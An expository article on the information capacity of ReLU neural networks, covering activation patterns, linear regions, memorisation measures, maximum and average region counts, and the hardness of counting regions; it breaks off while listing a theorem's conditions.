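# The information capacity of neural networks: how it depends on model size, training time and sample size

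## How a network divides its inputs, and three ways to measure capacity

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the function reproduces a collection of examples, such as photographs labeled with what they show. The network's capacity is, loosely, how much its parameters can express or hold. A network with too little capacity cannot fit its examples. A network with plenty of capacity can fit them in a way that carries over to new data, or it can just store them. Much of deep learning theory is an attempt to explain which of the two happens.

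Researchers measure this loose idea of capacity in several ways, and the results do not always change together. Some count how many regions a network divides the space of possible inputs into. Others check whether the network's internal state differs from one training example to the next, or count how many arbitrary labels or bits the network can store. All of these measures depend on the behaviour of one simple component, the neuron.

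### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w · x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. The most common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when it is zero.

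The neurons in a feed-forward network form layers, and each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer usually applies weights and biases with no ReLU. Without an activation function, any stack of layers reduces to a single linear formula, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

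Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Papers differ on whether they count the output layer, so here depth means the number of hidden layers. "Model size" can refer to width, depth, the total number of neurons or the number of parameters, which grow at different rates. A layer of q neurons with p inputs has q(p + 1) parameters, so doubling the width of two neighbouring hidden layers roughly quadruples the parameters between them. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons that takes a 28-by-28 colour image (2,352 numbers) and has ten outputs has 512 × 2,353 + 10 × 513 = 1,209,866 parameters. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) lists a network with exactly this many parameters.

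Training starts from an initialisation, a random setting of the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so the number of epochs is the number of times training has used each example. After training, researchers evaluate the network on a test set of examples they kept out of training. If it does much worse on the test set than on the training set, it has overfitted, which means it has memorised its training examples without learning much that applies to other examples.

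### Two neurons, four regions

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, so that every possible input is a point on a plane. It has one hidden layer of two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

and its output is y = h₁ + 2h₂.

The first neuron switches between off and on where x₁ − x₂ = 0. That is a straight line, the diagonal of the plane, with the neuron on below it and off above it. The second neuron switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The two lines cross at the point (1, 1) and cut the plane into four wedges. Inside a wedge neither neuron changes state. Each ReLU there either passes its total along unchanged or contributes nothing, and y reduces to a plain linear formula. With 1 for on and 0 for off, and the first neuron's digit first, the whole network looks like this:

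| Activation pattern | Where it holds | Output y | A point inside, and its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 2 | 0 | (0, 1) gives 0 |
| 10 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 2 | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) gives 1 |
| 01 | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 | (1, 2) gives 2 |
| 11 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2 | 3x₁ + x₂ − 4 | (2, 1) gives 3 |

The strings in the first column are activation patterns. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2017) defines the pattern over the entire network, with one digit for every neuron. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) calls the same object a neural code. The function has no jumps, so the formulas on either side of a dividing line agree on the line. The lines have no area, so the 2021 paper assumes that no example lands on one.

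Strictly, formulas such as 3x₁ + x₂ − 4 are affine, meaning linear plus a constant, though most researchers call both "linear". The constants come from the biases. In a network without biases, the maps are strictly linear and every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, as *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes.

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. All four occur here, but in other layers some may not. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of three neurons with two inputs, where the neurons' three lines cut the plane into seven regions. No point on the plane produces the eighth pattern, in which every neuron is off.

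A neuron in a later layer has a boundary line that bends. The example can be given a second hidden layer consisting of the single neuron max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 1), whose value becomes the new output. This neuron switches wherever the old output y equals 1, and because y has a different formula in each wedge, the boundary does too. It is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 under pattern 10, 3x₁ + x₂ = 5 under 11, and x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 under 01. Under 00 the old output is always 0, so the boundary never enters that wedge. The three pieces meet at (1.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 1.25), forming one line with two bends. A third layer's lines would bend wherever they crossed a boundary from either earlier layer. With more than two inputs, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts, hyperplanes, but the construction is the same.

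### When patterns and linear regions differ

The bent line cuts three of the four wedges in two, so the deeper network has seven activation patterns. In four of them the second-layer neuron is off, which makes the output zero regardless of the first layer. A linear region is a connected part of input space, as large as possible, on which the network computes a single linear function. The four patterns with zero output together form one linear region and the other three form one each, so the network has four linear regions.

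This is one of two ways the counts can differ, according to Hanin and Rolnick (2019) in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. When every neuron in a layer outputs zero, the distinctions drawn by earlier layers disappear from the output. The other way is for the kinks of different neurons to cancel by coincidence. For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z everywhere. Both neurons switch state where z = 0, but the function has no kink there. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) give the general condition for one hidden layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. Suppose several neurons share a boundary, so that neuron i applies its ReLU to cᵢz for a common z and has output weight aᵢ. The kink vanishes exactly when the sum of aᵢcᵢ over neurons with positive cᵢ equals the sum over neurons with negative cᵢ. In the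 example above, both sums are 1.

Such an exact balance is unlikely unless the weights are chosen to produce it. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, except at special weight settings, most activation patterns have their own linear function. The two counts are therefore usually close, and the number of patterns is always at least as large as the other.

The term "linear region" means different things in different papers. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and they show how much these can differ with a six-neuron network that computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). The network has seven activation patterns, but two of them hold only on half-lines, which have no area, so counting only two-dimensional pieces gives five. The function has three linear pieces, but one is not convex, so a definition that requires convex pieces splits it and gives four. Huchette and colleagues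 define a linear region by its activation pattern. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explicitly assumes that activation patterns and linear functions match, and remarks that earlier work had assumed this tacitly.

### Three measures of capacity

On either definition, a network with more regions can intuitively compute a more complicated function. Neither definition involves the training data, so the count covers the whole input space, including parts where no example will ever fall.

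A network could therefore have many regions but place its training examples in only a few of them. He et al. checked whether each example has its own activation pattern. Their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, where n is the number of examples and m is the number of distinct patterns among them. The ratio is zero when no two examples share a pattern.

Storage measures describe what a network can reproduce, without regard to geometry. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) uses the term memorisation capacity for the largest N such that a network, with suitable weights, can fit any labels on any N distinct inputs. The older VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest N for which every labelling is possible on at least one set of N inputs. The two measures differ even for a single straight line that splits a plane into two classes. Its VC dimension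 is three, because a line can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be divided in every way. Its memorisation capacity is only two, because when three points lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from the outer two.

Labels are an awkward unit because one drawn from ten equally likely classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, one drawn from two equally likely classes carries 1 bit, and plain text has no labels. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count bits directly. A record of 64 coin flips takes 64 bits to write down. If a trained model assigns that exact record a probability of 1/16, anyone with the model needs only 4 bits to specify it, so the model accounts for the other 60. Capacity is the largest total number of bits that training can store in the model, whatever the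 data, and dividing it by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

Four examples are enough to set these measures against one another. Take the four points in the table as a training set. Let the leftmost and rightmost, (0, 1) and (2, 1), belong to class A, and the other two, (1, 0) and (1, 2), to class B. The original two-neuron network gives every example its own pattern, so its redundancy ratio is a perfect zero. Yet with those hidden neurons, no choice of output weights gets all four labels right. The hidden values (h₁, h₂) are (0, 0) and (1, 1) for class A, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for class B. Suppose that some output a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + b were positive for both members of A and negative for both members of B. The two class A outputs add up to a₁ + a₂ + 2b, and so do the two class B outputs. The same number would have to be both positive and negative. (This is the exclusive-or problem,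 which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969 as something that a single layer of simple threshold units cannot solve.)

If the lines are moved so that the hidden neurons are max(0, x₁ − 1.2) and max(0, 0.8 − x₁), and the output is h₁ + h₂ − 0.4, the network labels all four points correctly. The two lines are now parallel, so there are three regions instead of four, and both members of class B share the pattern 00. This network is the better classifier even though it has fewer regions and a worse redundancy ratio. How well either network would classify a fifth point is a separate question.

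### Random labels

A network that labels thousands of training photographs correctly may have learned what cats look like, or it may have memorised each photograph. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by replacing every label in a standard image set with one drawn at random. The images, architecture and training procedure stay the same, but the images no longer carry any information about their labels, so any training accuracy above chance comes from memorisation. On new images the network can only guess, with an expected accuracy of at most 1/k for k classes, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

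Researchers can also randomise only some of the labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random, which was sometimes the correct one. With ten classes and p = 0.5, about 45% of the labels end up wrong.

Even with random labels, the images are still photographs with edges and textures in common. Attri and Guth (2026) caution in *Memorization in image classification* that such regularities can influence learning even when the labels mean nothing. Several experiments therefore scramble the inputs as well, either by shuffling the pixels of each image separately or by replacing the images with pure noise. Morris and colleagues do the equivalent for language models by using sequences of tokens (the units of text that such models process) drawn uniformly at random, which contain no pattern to generalise from.

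### What an architecture can represent and what training finds

Both two-neuron networks above have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. The architecture allows the second set of weights, but gradient descent starting from a random initialisation might not find it.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, give the two sides of this distinction names. Representational capacity is the set of functions that a model can express with some value of its parameters. Effective capacity belongs to a learning algorithm, by which they mean the model together with its training procedure, down to the learning rate and the number of epochs. It is the set of functions that the algorithm can reach on at least one dataset:

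EC(𝒜) = { h : there is a dataset D with h ∈ 𝒜(D) }

Here 𝒜(D) is a set because the same training procedure can produce different functions from the same data, depending on the random initialisation and batches. The definition includes the length of training, so training for longer can increase a network's effective capacity without adding neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick sketch a similar picture with one more layer. The functions that an architecture can express include a smaller set that gradient descent has a real chance of learning, and that set contains a still smaller one, the functions that networks compute at initialisation. They offer this as intuition, without formal definitions, but it helps in sorting the evidence. A proof that some choice of weights produces an enormous number of regions concerns the largest set. Raghu and colleagues objected in 2017 that such proofs relied on hand-chosen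 weights and did not show that trained networks ever resembled them. A measurement on a trained network can understate what the network can learn, because it describes one function, reached from one random start on one dataset. Harder data might have led the same network to a more complex function.

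## Theorems on the largest possible number of linear regions

The maximum number of linear regions an architecture can have, over all choices of weights, depends only on the number of inputs and the number of neurons in each layer, not on data or training. Mathematicians can therefore study it with geometry and counting alone. Their results are a large part of why researchers came to regard depth as a source of capacity.

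### One hidden layer

With two inputs, each of the n neurons in a first hidden layer switches along a straight line, so the largest number of regions is the largest number of pieces that n lines can cut a plane into.

Suppose someone draws the lines one at a time. The first line divides the plane into two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line can cross both earlier lines at different points. Those two points divide the third line into three segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two, making seven. A fourth line can cross the other three at different points, so it has four segments and adds four regions. Four neurons on two inputs therefore give at most 11 regions, and at least five of the 16 conceivable activation patterns never occur.

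The same argument works with any number of inputs d. A new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the earlier hyperplanes cut into pieces, and it adds one region for each of those pieces:

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

The solution is the formula that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For n = 4 and d = 2 this is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.

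A layer reaches this maximum when its hyperplanes are in general position. On a plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Randomly drawn hyperplanes almost surely satisfy this condition, as Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023) point out in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*.

If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern occurs. If there are many more neurons than inputs, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!, so doubling the width of a layer with two inputs multiplies the number of regions by only about four.

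### Folding

A second layer can do much better than a wider first layer. The simplest example has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and uses a function called the tent map:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

For x up to 1/2, the second ReLU outputs 0 and T(x) = 2x. For larger x, T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second, so T maps each half onto the whole interval. In effect, the two neurons fold the interval in the middle and stretch it back to its original length.

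A second copy of the same layer can take this output as its input. The second tent has its kink where T(x) = 1/2, which happens at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. The result has four pieces: 4x, 2 − 4x, 4x − 2 and 4 − 4x. A third layer makes eight. After k layers there are 2ᵏ pieces from only 2k neurons, because the next layer's weights can carry out the subtraction in T without extra neurons.

Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces. A network with one input and one hidden layer has at most one kink per neuron, so it would need at least 1,023 neurons to compute the same function.

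Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this idea to any number of inputs. Suppose a network has d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, none narrower than d. They proved that its maximum number of regions is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × ⌊n₂/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, d)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

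The proof builds a network with that many regions. It divides each layer except the last into d groups of p neurons, one group per input, and leaves any remaining neurons unused. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) gives the weights. For an input x between 0 and 1, the first neuron in a group computes ReLU(px), and neuron i, for i from 2 to p, computes ReLU(2px − 2(i − 1)). Adding these outputs with alternating signs gives a zigzag that folds the interval into p equal pieces, which for p = 2 is the tent map.

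With two inputs, a layer of four neurons has two pairs. One pair folds the square of possible inputs from left to right and the other folds it from top to bottom, so that each quarter of the square is mapped onto the full square. A second layer does the same, so 16 small squares are now each mapped onto the full square. The last layer cuts the full square into 11 regions with four lines instead of folding it. Each of the 16 small squares contains a copy of these regions, which gives a total of 4 × 4 × 11 = 176.

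A single layer with the same 12 neurons has at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 regions.

### Equal neurons are not equal parameters

The comparison between 176 and 79 slightly favours the deep network, because neurons in later layers take more inputs and so have more weights. With one output, a network with three layers of four neurons has 57 parameters, while one with a single layer of 12 has 49. A single-layer network with 57 parameters has 14 neurons and at most 106 regions, which is closer to 176 but still fewer.

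How quickly the maximum number of linear regions grows as a network gets larger depends on whether the extra parameters add layers or widen existing ones. If the width stays fixed, each new layer adds the same number of parameters and multiplies the maximum number of regions. Montúfar and colleagues conclude that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of parameters in deep networks and only polynomially in shallow ones.

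If the number of layers is fixed, the maximum number of linear regions does not grow exponentially with the number of parameters. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) shows that with d inputs, T hidden layers and at most Λ parameters, the maximum grows in proportion to Λ raised to the power d⌈T/2⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The exponent is therefore the same for one hidden layer and two. Adding the second layer doesn't raise it because the number of regions depends on the product of the two widths, which is also the number of weights between the layers and so is limited by Λ. A third layer doubles the exponent because the network can then have a narrow layer between two wide ones.

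### Upper bounds

The folding construction gives a lower bound on the maximum number of linear regions. Other weights might produce more regions, so an upper bound has to hold for every choice of weights. The crudest upper bound for a network with N neurons is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable activation patterns.

Raghu and colleagues found a much smaller upper bound by working through the layers in order. Within each region formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are hyperplanes, so Zaslavsky's formula limits how many pieces they can cut it into. Multiplying these limits over L layers of width n, with a fixed number of inputs d, gives a bound of order n^(dL). For example, a network with two inputs and three layers of four units can have at most 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 regions. The bound grows with width at the same rate as the number of regions in Montúfar and colleagues' construction.

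Raghu and colleagues also compared their upper bounds for networks with the same total number of neurons. The bound rises with each added layer until the layers are about three neurons wide. But a higher upper bound does not prove a higher maximum, and in some cases the maximum falls as the bound rises.

#### Narrow layers

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) tightened the bound by tracking how much information about the input survives each layer. For example, in a network with two inputs and a first layer of two neurons, the neurons' lines cut the input plane into four wedges. Where both neurons are on, their outputs can vary in two independent directions. Where only one is on, the next layer receives a single varying number, so the first layer has mapped the whole wedge onto a line. Where both are off, the next layer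 receives the same values for every input in the wedge.

A second layer of ten neurons can cut the first wedge into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces and each of the two line-like wedges into at most 11, but it cannot cut the last wedge at all. The total is at most 56 + 11 + 11 + 1 = 79 regions, no more than a single layer of 12 neurons can produce.

If the layer of ten neurons comes before the layer of two, the upper bound is 224. The folding construction reaches 100 regions, so the wide-first network has the higher maximum. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect: a narrow layer lowers the maximum more when it is near the input, because it restricts every layer after it.

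Their general formula handles all such cases at once. For L hidden layers, it is the sum of the products

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L from zero up for which no j_l exceeds d, n_l or any of the earlier differences n_k − j_k. In the proof, j_k corresponds to the number of neurons that are off in layer k, so n_k − j_k is the number that are on, and later layers cannot recover more independent directions than that.

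#### Many inputs

By the same reasoning, if a network has at least as many inputs as neurons in total, putting all the neurons in one hidden layer gives a strictly higher maximum number of linear regions than dividing them into several layers of equal width. This reverses the usual ranking of deep and shallow networks.

With at least N inputs, a single layer of N neurons can reach all 2ᴺ activation patterns. A deep network with N neurons in total cannot, because when every neuron in its first layer is off, the later layers receive a constant input and can have only one pattern. With four inputs, for example, one layer of four neurons has up to 16 regions, while two layers of two neurons have at most 11.

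Even a network that classifies small greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so this result covers any such network with up to 784 neurons. Montúfar and colleagues held the number of inputs fixed while the network grew, and under that assumption deep networks can have more linear regions than shallow ones. Both results are correct. For a given number of neurons and inputs, the upper bound is highest at some depth, and Serra and colleagues observe that this depth decreases as the number of inputs increases.

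#### Along a straight line

A bound that needs no geometry beyond one dimension comes from moving the input along a straight line and counting the pieces on the way. On any piece where the earlier layers are linear, the total inside a neuron rises or falls at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at most once. A layer of n neurons therefore cuts each piece into at most n + 1. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove the resulting bound for any number of inputs:

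pieces along a line ≤ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

This is 13 for one layer of 12 neurons and 125 for three layers of four.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the size of network needed to represent a given function. A function with 1,000 pieces along some line needs at least 999 neurons in one hidden layer, but three layers of nine neurons might be enough, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Serra and colleagues proved that a network with one input can reach this product exactly if every layer has at least three neurons, so in that case 27 neurons are enough to produce 1,000 pieces.

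### How far apart the bounds remain

The maximum number of linear regions is known exactly for networks with one hidden layer, and for deep networks with a one-dimensional input and at least three neurons per layer. Serra and Ramalingam note in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) that the general upper and lower bounds for deep networks coincide only when the input is one-dimensional.

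The table shows how much uncertainty remains about the maximum for networks with twelve neurons and two inputs. Its lower bounds come from Montúfar and colleagues, except for the network with two layers of six, where a later construction by Serra and colleagues gives a higher bound. The original folding construction flattens the part of each input's range below zero to a constant, so later layers can't divide it. The newer one keeps every piece sloped so that they can, but it needs at least three times as many neurons per layer as there are inputs.

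| Widths of the hidden layers | Parameters, with one output | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49 | 79 | 79 |
| 2, 10 | 47 | 56 | 79 |
| 10, 2 | 55 | 100 | 224 |
| 6, 6 | 67 | 352 | 484 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 57 | 176 | 1,331 |

These bounds do not show whether a network with three layers of four units can have more linear regions than one with two layers of six, because the deeper network has the larger upper bound but the smaller lower bound.

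The gap between the upper and lower bounds widens with depth. In wide networks with d inputs, adding a layer of n neurons multiplies the upper bound by about nᵈ/d! and the lower bound by about (n/d)ᵈ, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of about dᵈ/d! per layer. This factor is 2 for two inputs and about 2,756 for ten. Descriptions of the bounds as "tight" refer to how they grow with width when the depth and number of inputs are fixed.

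### Counting the regions of a particular network

The formulas above give the maximum number of regions over all weights. Stargalla and colleagues showed in 2025 that counting the regions of a single network with known weights is in general no easier than finding this maximum.

A computer can quickly tell whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region by checking whether the kinks on each shared boundary cancel. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions in use, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Zaslavsky's formula does not help, because it assumes general position, and particular weights can make many hyperplanes meet in the same place. The proof of hardness takes an arbitrary collection of hyperplanes through the origin and builds a network with one neuron for each, so that every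 cell between the hyperplanes has its own linear function. Counting the network's regions would then count the cells, a problem already known to be #P-hard.

With two hidden layers, even telling whether a network has more than one linear region becomes intractable. Stargalla and colleagues translate a logical formula with v true-or-false variables and m clauses into a network with 4v + m neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second. Each way of setting the variables corresponds to a corner of a v-dimensional cube. If a setting satisfies the formula, the network's output has a small bump around that corner. If no setting does, the output is zero everywhere, so there is only one linear region. An algorithm that could always tell quickly whether such a network has more than one region would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe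 is impossible.

This second result applies to the four definitions that depend on the function. Under the two that count activation patterns, the question is trivial, since any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight produces two patterns. For the same four definitions, it is NP-hard to approximate the number of regions within a factor of 2ᵈ + 1 when the network has three or more hidden layers and d inputs. It remains open whether a good approximation is possible with one hidden layer.

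An algorithm can count a network's activation patterns, or the distinct linear functions it computes, with a reasonable amount of memory, although it may take exponential time. The hardness results all concern worst cases, and exact counting is still feasible for small networks. Serra and colleagues did it for networks of 22 neurons using integer programming. Serra and Ramalingam later developed a faster method that samples activation patterns and gives a lower bound on the count that holds with a stated probability.

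### More regions do not always mean more capacity

Textbooks often present these theorems as statements about capacity in general. For example, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) restates the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues and concludes that "depth is fundamentally more powerful than width".

A network with too few linear regions cannot perform some tasks. If the correct labels along some line alternate between two classes 100 times, the network's output has to change sign 100 times. A linear piece can change sign only once, so the network needs at least 100 pieces. The folding construction also proves that a deep network can compute certain functions, such as the 1,024-piece zigzag, with 20 neurons, while a shallow network needs over a thousand.

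A network with many linear regions cannot necessarily do something different in each of them, because the regions that folding creates are copies. The tent map sends both 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2, so the later layers receive the same number for both inputs and must return the same answer. Adding layers creates more pieces on each side of the fold, but the two sides remain mirror images. Changing the first layer to move the fold from 0.5 to 0.6 separates 0.1 from 0.9, but it then gives 0.1 the same output as a point near 0.93 and shifts every later fold.

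Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. Specifying an arbitrary 1,024-piece function on an interval takes 2,048 numbers: 1,024 slopes, 1,023 kink positions and one starting value. The ten-layer network that computes the zigzag has only 61 parameters. Montúfar and colleagues note that the number of parameters limits the dimension of the set of functions a network can compute, however many regions those functions have.

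A parameter can in principle hold any real number, so a low dimension alone does not prove that the network cannot store many labels. The argument can be made exact for the networks that Nakahara and colleagues studied, in which each weight and bias can only be −1, 0 or 1. They show that the maximum number of linear regions still grows exponentially with depth. By their bound, a network with one input and 20 hidden layers of 16 neurons, with a ReLU in every second layer, can have at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, linear regions.

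The network has 5,217 parameters, each with three possible values, so there are 3^5,217, or about 2^8,269, ways to set them. Fitting every two-class labelling of N examples takes 2ᴺ different functions. The network therefore cannot fit all labellings of any set of more than 8,268 examples, even if every example has its own region. Its region count overstates the number of arbitrary labels it can store by a factor of more than 100.

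The choice of activation function can also raise the number of regions without adding parameters. Su and Liu compare ReLU networks with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate function for each connection. With at most Λ parameters and T layers, the maximum number of regions for piecewise-linear Kolmogorov–Arnold networks grows as Λ to the power dT. When T is even, this exponent is twice that of a ReLU network with T hidden layers. Since the parameter budget is the same, the additional regions must depend on one another even more heavily.

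Montúfar and colleagues suggest that the dependence between regions, an "intrinsic rigidity caused by the replications", could help deep networks generalise, since a network that must treat many parts of the input space alike has less freedom to fit each example separately. Serra and colleagues worry that a network with enough regions to single out every training example might generalise badly. Neither idea follows from the counting theorems, which do not involve data.

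Ordinary networks may not come near the maximum, since the average number of regions at random initialisation does not grow exponentially with depth. Montúfar and colleagues point out that their construction does not require perfectly tuned weights. Each region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights leaves at least as many regions as before. Randomly chosen weights therefore have some chance of producing that many, although Montúfar and colleagues add that this chance may be very small.

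## The number of regions in a typical, randomly initialised network

An ordinary network starts with random weights, so the number of linear regions it has when training begins is also random. In two papers published in 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that the average number depends on how many neurons the network has, and hardly at all on how those neurons are divided into layers.

One reason to expect this is that folding constructions are fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the linear pieces disappeared.

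### Regions along a line

Their first result is that, as an input moves along a straight line, the average number of regions it passes through at initialisation is proportional to the length of the path and to the total number of neurons.

The proof considers one neuron at a time. Every boundary on the line is a point where some neuron switches on or off, so the number of pieces is at most one plus the total number of switches. Let g(t) be the weighted sum that reaches a neuron, without its bias b, when the input is at position t. The neuron switches wherever the graph of g crosses the level −b. Over a short step dt, g changes by about |g′(t)| dt, and the neuron switches during that step only if −b lies in this narrow range of values. If the probability density of the bias never exceeds B, the chance of that is at most B |g′(t)| dt. Adding up the steps over a segment of length s gives

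expected switches of one neuron ≤ B × G × s

where G is an upper limit on the average size of the slope. With N neurons, the expected number of regions is at most 1 + BGsN.

This bound does not include the number of regions that earlier layers have made. A neuron deep in the network may receive a sum with many kinks, but it switches only where the sum crosses a level set by the neuron's bias. To switch many times, the neuron needs a sum that swings back and forth across that level, and a bias that puts the level within the range of the swings. That takes either steep slopes or carefully chosen biases. The ten-layer zigzag network has steep slopes, which double with every layer and reach 1,024.

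Standard initialisation keeps the slopes moderate by giving each weight a variance of 2/p, where p is the number of inputs to the neuron. With this variance, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average slope by a constant that grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. The sum is about 0.16 for five layers of 32 neurons, but 20 for a hundred layers of five. The claim that depth does not matter therefore applies to networks whose layers are wide compared with their depth. For ReLU networks, they also prove a lower bound proportional to the number of neurons, so the growth is linear.

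#### One switch per neuron

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, found the constant for networks with one input and very wide layers. Over the whole line, each neuron switches once on average. A first-layer neuron with weight w always switches exactly once, at −b/w. A neuron in a later layer may switch several times or never. Kogan and colleagues calculated how likely such a neuron is to have opposite signs at two neighbouring points, then added up these probabilities along the line. Between −a and a, a neuron in layer ℓ switches on average

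(2/π) × arctan( √2 a / (√ℓ σ) )

times, where σ is the standard deviation of the biases. As a grows, this approaches one in every layer. A switch at a given point has no effect on the output only if some later layer is entirely off there, which for a layer of 32 neurons has a probability of 2⁻³².

Because ℓ is in the denominator, the switches of later layers lie farther from the origin on average, so depth can reduce the number of regions on a bounded interval. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, derived a similar formula starting from networks of finite width. They checked it by simulation between −1 and 1, using half the usual weight variance. Networks with three layers of 64 neurons had 68.7 regions on average, where the formula predicted 69.1. Arranging the same 192 neurons in layers of 128 and 64 gave 86 regions.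 For a single layer of 192 neurons, the formula gives 97.

#### The gap for five layers of 32 neurons

A network with one input and five layers of 32 neurons has 160 neurons, so it should have about 161 regions over the whole line on average. With σ = 1, about 73 of the 160 switches should fall between −1 and 1. Some choice of weights gives the maximum of 33⁵ = 39,135,393 regions, which is about 243,000 times the average. For a single layer of 160 neurons, the average equals the maximum, because almost every choice of weights gives 161 regions.

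Qi and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for choosing a network's size from the typical number of regions instead of the maximum. If a task needs Q pieces along typical lines, and networks of the chosen kind produce α regions per neuron, the network should have about Q/α neurons. With α = 1, the rule gives about 1,000 neurons for a function with 1,000 pieces, although 27 would be enough with ideal weights.

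### More than one dimension

With d inputs, the boundaries between regions are surfaces. The first 2019 paper shows that their average total area per unit of volume is again proportional to the number of neurons, N. The points within a small distance ε of a boundary fill a volume of roughly ε times the boundary's area, so most points lie outside that volume if ε is well below 1/N. The average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary is therefore at least a constant divided by N.

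Hanin and Rolnick connect this distance with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They argue that a network is unlikely to classify two inputs in the same region differently, because it applies the same linear formula to both. This is only a heuristic, since the formula's output can change sign within a region.

The second paper counts the regions themselves. In a large enough cube, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

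(TN)ᵈ / d!

when N is at least d, where T is a constant that does not depend on depth except through the sizes of the slopes and the bias densities. The proof counts corners. Every region that reaches into the cube has at least one corner, either inside the cube, where the boundaries of d neurons meet, or on the cube's surface, where fewer are needed. There are about Nᵈ/d! ways to choose d neurons, each choice produces a limited number of meeting points on average, and at most 2ᵈ regions touch any one corner.

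The theorem has four conditions:

- The weights have a joint probability density, so no exact combination of weights has a positive probability.
- Any group of biases has a density, given the weights and the other biases.
- For every neuron and every whole number m, the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most Cᵐ, for some constant C.
- The joint density of any k biases is at most Kᵏ, for some constant K.

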